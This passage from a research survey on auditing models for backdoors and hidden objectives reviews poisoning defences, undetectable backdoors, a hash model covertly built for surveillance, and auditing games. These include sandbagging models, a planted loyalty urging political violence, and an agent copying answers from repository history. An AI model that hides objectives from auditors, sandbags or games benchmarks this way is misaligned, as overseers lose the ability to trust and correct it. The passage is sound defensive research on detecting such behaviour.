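g(k) is a model's average performance on examples with the feature after training on exactly k other examples that have it. If a backdoor works, g is low when k is 0 and high when k includes all the planted examples, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, it would make a more effective trigger than the planted one, and there would be no reason for a defence to pick out the planted one.

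To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, they proceed as follows:

1. Train 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the training images.
2. Estimate how much the presence of each training image changes the result on every other image.
3. Search for a set of images that strongly help one another. Start with a random set and keep swapping images in and out while this improves the total.
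4. Repeat the search 1,000 times for each of several set sizes, and score each image by how often it ends up in the final set.
5. Remove the 10% of images with the highest scores and retrain.

If the backdoor is stronger than every other feature by a large enough margin and the estimates in step 2 are accurate, the best possible set consists of exactly the planted images. The search in step 3 is a faster approximation that may not find this set.

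The tests covered eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with poisoning rates from 1.5% to 10%. The scores had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.96. The next table shows how often the retrained networks correctly classified images containing the trigger, so a low figure means the backdoor still worked.

| Defence | Worst result | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 76% |
| Activation clustering | 11% | 83% |
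| Spectral signatures | 13% | 86% |
| SPECTRE (six attacks only) | 20% | 81% |
| Incompatibility clustering | 71% | 86% |
| Strongest feature | 83% | 85% |

The new method was the most consistent, but incompatibility clustering did slightly better on six of the eight attacks. The new method also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 86–87% to 83–85%, because it removed many harmless images. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, at least 85% of the images it removed were harmless.

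The assumption was false in one of the eight attacks. Khaddaj and colleagues compared each image's estimated link to the backdoor with the true list of planted images, and the AUROC was at least 0.97 for seven attacks but 0.61 for the other. That attack planted so many images that half of them were enough to teach the backdoor fully, so adding more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training each network on 30% of the data instead of half raised the AUROC to 0.99. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were planted, but an auditor would not know this.

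Every dataset has a strongest feature, so this method produces a top 10% even when the data are clean. For the supplier model, the strongest feature might be that a message is in Welsh or asks for a refund. The favouritism changes only a few words in some replies, so it would probably rank much lower. Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature makes sense for attackers who need it to work nearly every time, but a hidden objective can be useful to its author with a much weaker effect. Training 100,000 copies of a large language model would also be far too expensive.

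### When hidden-task inputs are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if hidden-task inputs are rare enough. Suppose that 100 of a million messages are hidden-task inputs, and a detector flags 95% of them along with 1% of the ordinary messages:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-task messages | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Ordinary messages | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
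| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged messages, or 0.94%, are hidden-task messages. If 50 of 1,000 messages were hidden-task messages, the same detector would flag about 47 of them and 10 ordinary ones, so 83% of its flags would be correct.

This problem can occur even with an excellent AUROC. If the scores of both kinds of message followed bell curves of equal width, this detector would have an AUROC above 0.997. For half of its flags to be correct, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, an auditor would need to test about 30,000 clean messages with no false alarms.

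The detector is still useful as a filter, because hidden-task messages are 94 times as common among the flagged messages as in the full million. An auditor who read 320 randomly chosen flagged messages would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one hidden-task message, but might not notice the bias in it.

A second detector with the same accuracy would help a great deal if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Both would flag about 90 of the same hidden-task messages and 100 of the same ordinary ones, so nearly half of their shared flags would be correct. In practice, detectors may make similar errors, as the closely correlated scores in Johnston and colleagues' tests suggest.

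Clustering the flagged messages could also help if the 95 hidden-task messages resemble one another and the false alarms are scattered. But false alarms may form groups of their own, as they probably did in the two clean CIFAR-10 networks. The auditor might then have to investigate several harmless groups before finding the hidden-task messages.

### A hidden purpose with no examples to find

Grouping can't reveal a hidden task if none of the inputs involve it. *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (Jain, Creţu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Some governments have considered requiring phones to check photographs against a database of known illegal images before a messaging app encrypts them. The check uses a model that turns each photograph into a short list of numbers, called a hash, so that edited copies of a picture have similar hashes. Jain and colleagues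 trained models to do this and also to give similar hashes to all photographs of one particular person.

Each of the ten models had a different target. The models typically recognised 67.2% of new photographs of their target, compared with 1.2% for ordinary models without the hidden purpose. They matched copies of images as well as the ordinary models did, and raised about as many false matches in a simulated deployment. They were also no better at recognising other people, so a general test for face recognition would not have exposed them. To start the surveillance, an attacker would need to add only one illegal-looking image to the database, altered so that its hash matches the target's.

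To see whether an auditor would notice anything inside one of these models, Jain and colleagues averaged the activations of 512 neurons near its output. The averages looked similar for 1,000 images from the copy-matching test and 1,000 photographs of people other than the target, which they present as evidence that the second purpose is hidden. But neither set included the target, so the comparison could not have shown whether the model treats the target differently. They did see a difference when they used photographs of the target, but they argue that a realistic auditor wouldn't have those photographs.

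This experiment shows how a hidden task can escape an auditor who has no inputs for that task, but it doesn't show that the model processes such inputs normally. The target's photographs seem to form a tight group, since replacing 100 hashes of the target with their average hardly reduced recognition. If a collection included enough photographs of the target, clustering the hashes might well reveal them, although the researchers didn't test this. They also examined the activations of only one dual-purpose model. Some of the difference they saw may arise because photographs of the same person look alike, which would affect an ordinary model too.

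A private individual would rarely appear in an auditor's collection. If the target is in one photograph in ten million, a random collection of a million photographs has about a 10% chance of including the target. The supplier model is easier to audit in this respect, because 5% of the company's real messages mention the favoured supplier.

Jain and colleagues trained their models to bring the target's photographs together, but a developer who expects an audit might try to prevent visible groups. Khaddaj and colleagues note that attackers can defeat a defence if they know it relies on separation in the activations. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect certain backdoors, even with full access to the model and its training data.

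### Objectives that affect most or all inputs

Most grouping methods treat the smaller group as suspicious, so they can fail when a hidden objective is common. This probably explains the poor results in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* at 10% poisoning. The 10% was a share of the whole dataset, but every planted image went into a single class, which ended up with 5,000 ordinary images and 5,000 planted ones. The clustering method ignored any group with more than 35% of a class and flagged nothing.

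The spectral score also got worse as the planted share of the class grew. Its AUROC was 0.93 when planted images made up 9% of the class, 0.81 at 33%, and 0.55 at 50%. The paper leaves this unexplained, but the way the score works suggests a reason. The class average, from which it measures distance, moves towards the planted images as their number grows. If the centres of the two groups are 10 units apart, their distances from the overall average are as follows:

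| Share of hidden-task inputs | Distance of hidden-task group | Distance of ordinary group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 33% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 9.5 |

When hidden-task inputs make up 50% of the data, both groups are equally far from the average, so a score based on that distance can't distinguish them, even though the groups are as far apart as they are at lower percentages. At 95%, the ordinary inputs are the outliers. An auditor could still learn something by reading both groups, but a procedure that examines only the smaller one would miss the hidden-task inputs.

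Grouping can miss a hidden objective that affects every input, because no unaffected inputs are left to form a separate group. Suppose the supplier model worded every reply to signal how likely the customer was to switch supplier. Every message would need the extra processing, so it would be part of the model's normal activity. Messages might still vary in how strongly they suggested that the customer would switch, but this could produce a gradual range instead of separate groups.

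A trusted set wouldn't help either, because any messages the auditor put in it would also involve the hidden task, so a detector fitted to that set would treat the signalling as normal. A reference model without the objective might differ from the supplier model on every message, but so might any model with different training. The auditor would then need to find out what the difference does, without a group of unusual messages to guide the search.

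## Can auditors get from a suspicious group to the objective behind it?

Even if a method puts the supplier model's 50 affected messages in their own group, the auditor still has to describe what the messages share, form a hypothesis about what the model does with them, and test it on new messages. Most studies of grouping stop before these steps, because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves and only need to check whether the right inputs ended up together. Auditing games give a better idea of how hard the remaining steps are.

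### Describing the group

The quickest way to describe a group is to have a language model read some of its members. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests from records of AI agents at work, did this for 20,000 sessions. One model wrote two short phrases for each session, one for its subject and one for its type of task. K-means sorted the subject phrases into 20 groups and the task phrases into another 20, and a stronger model named the groups and checked that they were coherent. Such groups are easy to name because they consist of similar phrases.

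Groups based on activations can be much harder to name. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) clustered sentences from a model's reasoning into 12 groups by their activations, then compared the groups with labels for the role each sentence played. The match scored 0.131 on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match), so the researchers numbered the groups instead of naming them. The groups may reflect real differences in processing, but an auditor can't easily form a hypothesis from a group that has only a number.

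A description can also be accurate and still miss the point. "Questions that mention one supplier" fits the 50 messages and sounds harmless. Comparing models can show what is unusual, as Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, did for AI agents. Their tool summarises each action an agent takes, leaves out details of the particular task, and places similar summaries close together on a map. For each model and each point on the map, it then computes

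difference = density of this model's actions − average density of the other models' actions

A person reads actions from the regions with the largest differences and decides whether anything is wrong.

On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite deleted code, the map highlighted one model's searches through the project's history. The history still contained the original code, and the model was copying it. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed this, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. Across three tests, reviewers who followed the tool's suggested order would have reached a confirmed problem after one, four and three actions on average, compared with six, 91 and 29 if they had read at random.

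Hodoscope groups actions by their text, not inputs by a model's internal processing, and copying an answer is fairly easy to recognise. Even so, when Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar search, the model judged it to be routine until they gave it a report describing the exploit. An auditor reading 50 plausible recommendations could make the same mistake.

### Testing a hypothesis

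Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, went all the way from groups of inputs to tested hypotheses. They looked for factors that affect a model's decisions about job candidates, loans and university admissions but that it rarely gives as reasons:

1. Sort the inputs into ten groups by the similarity of their text, and take three examples from each.
2. Have a language model read these 30 examples, without the target model's answers, and suggest factors that might affect the decisions.
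3. For each factor, write two versions of many inputs, one that emphasises the factor and one that removes it.
4. Discard a factor if its two versions also differ in some other way that might matter.
5. Compare the target model's decisions on the two versions, and check whether its reasoning cites the factor.

Tests on seven models found preferences that the researchers had not specified in advance, such as one for candidates who speak Spanish. On 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as members of a minority religion. Nobody would notice an effect this small by reading individual decisions. When the sentence changed the decision, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

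McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the decision changes. Suppose the auditor of the supplier model writes 200 new messages in two versions, one naming the favoured supplier and the other a competitor with an equivalent part. In 170 pairs, the model treats the two firms alike. In 24 it recommends only the favoured supplier's part, and in six only the competitor's. If the model had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 24 to six would occur about 0.14% of the time.

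The more hypotheses the auditor tried, the less convincing this result is. Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. The result passes with 20 hypotheses, where the threshold is 0.25%, but fails with 100, where it is 0.05%. A good group therefore helps even if it only reduces the number of hypotheses to test.

The new messages matter because the hypothesis came from the original 50, so a coincidence among them could seem to confirm it. The auditor should also swap the names in messages outside the group to see whether the preference appears there too. Depending on access, the auditor can also steer the model with a suspicious gradient atom, retrain it without the group, or try related prompts that activation-matched finetuning ranks highly. Cho and colleagues warn that even if changing a group's internal features has the expected effect,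 those features may not be the only explanation.

### How often do investigators find the behaviour?

*AuditBench* measures how often an investigator identifies a hidden behaviour without knowing what to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations on AI safety, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models were trained on documents describing the behaviour and half on conversations demonstrating it. The models also differ in how readily they disclose it.

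The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour each time. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten was right. This rule is generous, because an auditor with ten theories about the supplier model would still have to rule out at least nine.

| Tools | Success rate |
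|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat plus text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat plus having the model write users' messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Chat plus writing the start of the model's replies, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Chat plus any of these three without the help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat plus records from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
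| Chat plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three most successful tools uses the model's internals. Their advantage was largest on models trained on documents, where assisted text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time. On models that were trained on conversations and were least likely to admit the behaviour, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

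Tools that read or change a model's internals helped only on some models. On the document-trained models that were more willing to admit their behaviour, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On similar models trained on conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without them. On the less willing models of both kinds, the tools reduced the rate by three to four percentage points.

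A good lead can help an auditor identify a hidden behaviour. One model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The agent rarely found this behaviour through chat, and none of the tools for examining the model's internals helped. When the agent had the model write users' messages, many of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A group of inputs that all meet the condition that triggers a hidden behaviour could provide the same kind of lead.

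Results still depend heavily on how a model learned its behaviour. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes a later method that compares a model's parameters with its base model's and keeps only the main direction of change. The method succeeded on 85–98% of document-trained *AuditBench* models but only 18–38% of conversation-trained ones. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that all their models may be easier to audit than models whose behaviour arises less directly, because narrow training changes only a small part of a model's representations.

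### Evidence that investigators don't use

Several tools produced good evidence when tested separately but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often underuse their tools. When an agent had text completion but no help using it, it didn't try the tool in two-thirds of runs. When it could write the start of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. Having a second model write varied prompts and return all the results at once largely solved this problem.

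Some tools distract agents from things they would otherwise have found. After reading Petri's records, agents questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and half of the agents used their questions to follow up ideas from the records, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty made models confess to faults they didn't have, and agents then investigated the false confessions.

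Even relevant evidence may not lead to the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder flagged features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. In another case, Petri's records plainly described a model growing more enthusiastic as the conversation went on, but agents mistook this for flattery.

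All three problems could arise with groups of inputs. An auditor might read a few messages and move on, or spend the available time on the Welsh-language group. An auditor who noticed that 50 messages mention one supplier might conclude that the supplier's catalogue is hard for the model to process.

### The sandbagging game

Human auditors have had similar difficulties. Taylor and colleagues ran their sandbagging game in two rounds of five models each, with one detecting team of three or four people. In the practice round, which used simpler models, the team caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. In the harder round, it classified only one of the five models correctly.

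To win that round, the team had to give each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each benign model no more than 50%, and support its accusations with clear evidence. Before it was allowed to train the models, the team gave the three benign models probabilities of 91% to 95%. It also called one of the sandbaggers, Cedar, the only model fit to deploy. One of the benign models was a copy of the team's trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a more capable model, so it mistook ordinary failures for deliberate ones. Taylor and colleagues add that the scoring rules probably encouraged exaggerated probabilities.

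The team had better evidence about Cedar from a classifier that checks a model's activations for signs of deception. It gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but it also reacted to harmless habits in other models, such as double negatives, and the team didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

Once the team could train the models, it trained them on one correct solution to a test and looked for large improvements. This exposed one sandbagger, Cedar, and cleared one benign model. But another benign model improved by ten percentage points on one test, so the team continued to suspect it. The second sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges. The team ran out of time to train Oak on one of these challenges and wrongly cleared it.

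Later analysis found that this training would have raised Oak's score on the challenges by about 35 points, probably enough to convince the team. But by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging and on which tests. This let them adjust a method until it worked, recognise relevant signs among many irrelevant ones, and avoid false leads.

Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found prominent features in the sandbaggers related to programming errors, hedging and refusal, which looked like evidence of sandbagging. But during the same tests, the most active feature in the original Llama model concerned refusing unethical requests. A team that didn't know which models were sandbagging might have taken that as evidence too. The researchers remained divided on whether the method would have helped.

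Much of the evidence on grouping depends on already knowing the answer. For example, Kangaslahti and colleagues needed it to pick out POLCA's best cluster, and Le and colleagues needed the trigger to choose their best settings. The sandbagging game avoids this problem, but it involved only ten models and one team, which is too few to estimate detection rates reliably.

### Which twin did the red team compromise?

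*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti et al., 2025) made the first step easier. The blue team received two similar models and had to say which one the red team had compromised. In the first round, the models were image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, and the compromised one usually labelled pictures with a small red triangle in the corner as trucks. The red team offered hints, including that trucks were over-represented in the compromised model's training data.

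| Method | Correct without hints | Correct with the truck hint |
|---|---|---|
| See which model is easier to fool with tiny changes to the image | 82% | 100% |
| Compare how much each pixel contributes to the answer | 73% (11 of 15 pairs) | – |
| Compare the models' internal features | 60% (9 of 15 pairs) | – |
| Add random noise and compare the loss of accuracy | 58% | 54% |

Guessing would be right half the time, and would get 11 or more of the 15 pairs right about 6% of the time, so the pixel result is only weak evidence. The comparison of internal features used the models' scores for "truck", so it may not have been as free of hints as the researchers' table suggests. Another method, which searches for the changes to the activations that most alter the output, was right only 43% of the time.

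The most successful method identified the compromised model but not its trigger. The tiny changes that made the model label pictures as trucks formed no recognisable pattern, let alone a red triangle. The equivalent for the supplier model would be proving that someone had tampered with it without learning which supplier benefits.

The blue team also tried clustering the pixel contributions, but it had to adjust the settings for each pair of models. It used several standard methods to look for structure in the activations as well. Balappanawar and colleagues report no success rate for either attempt.

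A later round resembled the supplier model more closely. The red team trained a small language model to promote Tide, a detergent brand, in answers about laundry. With laundry-related prompts as hints, the blue team got the model to invent companies with "Tide" in their names, and found that emojis also led it to promote the brand. Gradients and several other ways of examining the model's internals revealed nothing useful. Balappanawar and colleagues conclude that effective auditing of language models requires some hint about the inputs involved. Grouping inputs might supply one by picking out the laundry questions, but they did not test this.

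### Finding out whom a model favours

Lamerton and Roger varied how much auditors knew about a hidden loyalty. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. If a user had extreme views that would benefit the politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even through violence. It did so in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions.

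The auditors used five fixed techniques, such as asking about loyalties directly or writing the start of the model's reply. With each technique, they collected 30 outputs from each model at each level of knowledge:

| What the auditors knew | Detection rate across the three models |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Also the situation that sets this one off | 0% |
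| Also the politician, but not the situation | 0–17%, depending on the technique and model |

Knowing the politician helped somewhat, but knowing the situation didn't. A single result of 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%, but every technique got that result on every model at the first three levels, which is strong evidence that these techniques rarely work.

Inspecting the training data was more productive. Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted conversations into ordinary ones at three concentrations and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were. When 12.5% of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at 3.125%, one of three. Even one such conversation might be enough to start an investigation. But a reviewer would immediately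 recognise that these conversations encourage political violence, whereas the supplier model's biased conversations would look like ordinary customer service.

Lamerton and Roger checked whether the loyalty was to this politician in particular by repeating an automated audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians substituted. The intended beneficiary stood out on three of four measures of concerning behaviour. In a separate test with the fixed techniques, the model showed the loyalty in 18% of outputs for that politician and 4–8% for the others. The auditors already knew the politician and the situation in both tests. When they knew only the politician, the automated audit showed no clear difference.

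Swapping beneficiaries can also show that a hypothesis is too narrow. One version of the model encouraged extreme action for other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations, though Lamerton and Roger think the true figure may be closer to 13. Most of these conversations involved politicians who were politically similar to the intended one, so the model had apparently learned to favour a category of politician. An auditor of the supplier model should therefore try several competitors, including some that share the favoured firm's country or price range, before deciding what the model prefers.

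The auditor also needs a clean model for comparison. In the automated audit with full information, the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model produced loyal-looking replies in 70% of runs, while the version trained to favour the politician did so in 40%.

Lamerton and Roger suggest that auditors could find a loyalty by testing every combination of beneficiary and situation, but this quickly requires too many conversations. With 100 possible beneficiaries, 50 situations and 20 conversations for each combination, an auditor would need 100,000 conversations. If a suspicious group narrowed the search to five beneficiaries and two situations, 200 would be enough.

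### An experiment to test grouping

No auditing game found so far has tested unsupervised grouping of inputs as a separate tool. Zhong and colleagues measured how much reading their tool saves, but it groups agents' actions. Arcuschin and colleagues group inputs by text to get varied examples, but don't report how well their method works without this step. *Diff Mining* (2026) infers what a model learned in later training by comparing its outputs with those of its base model. It can sort the word fragments that later training made more likely into clusters, one for each thing learned, and an AI investigator gets better results when given the fragments it finds. This is encouraging, but the method groups fragments of output instead of inputs.

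A direct test could use models with hidden preferences like the supplier model's, along with clean models and models with harmless quirks. Every auditor would get the same collection of inputs, prepared by people who don't know the hidden preferences. The share of hidden-task inputs should vary, for example from 5% to 0.1%. The researchers would randomly assign each audit to one of four conditions:

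| Condition | What the auditor gets besides chat | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| No groups | The inputs in random order | How well auditors do without grouping |
| Random groups | Groups with no basis, presented as real | Whether any list of groups changes how auditors search |
| Text groups | Groups of inputs with similar wording | How much ordinary clustering by topic helps |
| Internal groups | Groups based on activations, gradients or attributions | Whether looking inside the model adds anything |

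The most important comparison is between groups based on the messages' text and groups based on the model's internals. The 50 supplier messages share a name, so clustering the text alone might find them just as well, without access to the model. The researchers should fix all the clustering settings beforehand on separate models, because adjusting them afterwards would again let knowledge of the answer influence the groups.

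All auditors should have the same amount of time and the same background information. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that automated audit results can depend on the context the auditor receives, so even a longer description of one tool could distort the comparison.

Scoring should be strict. *Distill to Detect* (2026) counts an audit as successful only if the final report names the concrete preference, such as a preference for owls. By that standard, an auditor of the supplier model would have to name the supplier, not just report "commercial bias", and support the claim by swapping names in new messages. Accusing a clean model would count as an error. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* suggests testing methods that compare two models by giving the auditor two identical ones and seeing whether it reports a difference.

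If auditors succeeded 35% of the time without groups, the experiment would need about 96 independent audits per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 55%. Repeated audits of the same model aren't fully independent, so the researchers would need dozens of different hidden preferences, many more than the 14 behaviours in *AuditBench*.
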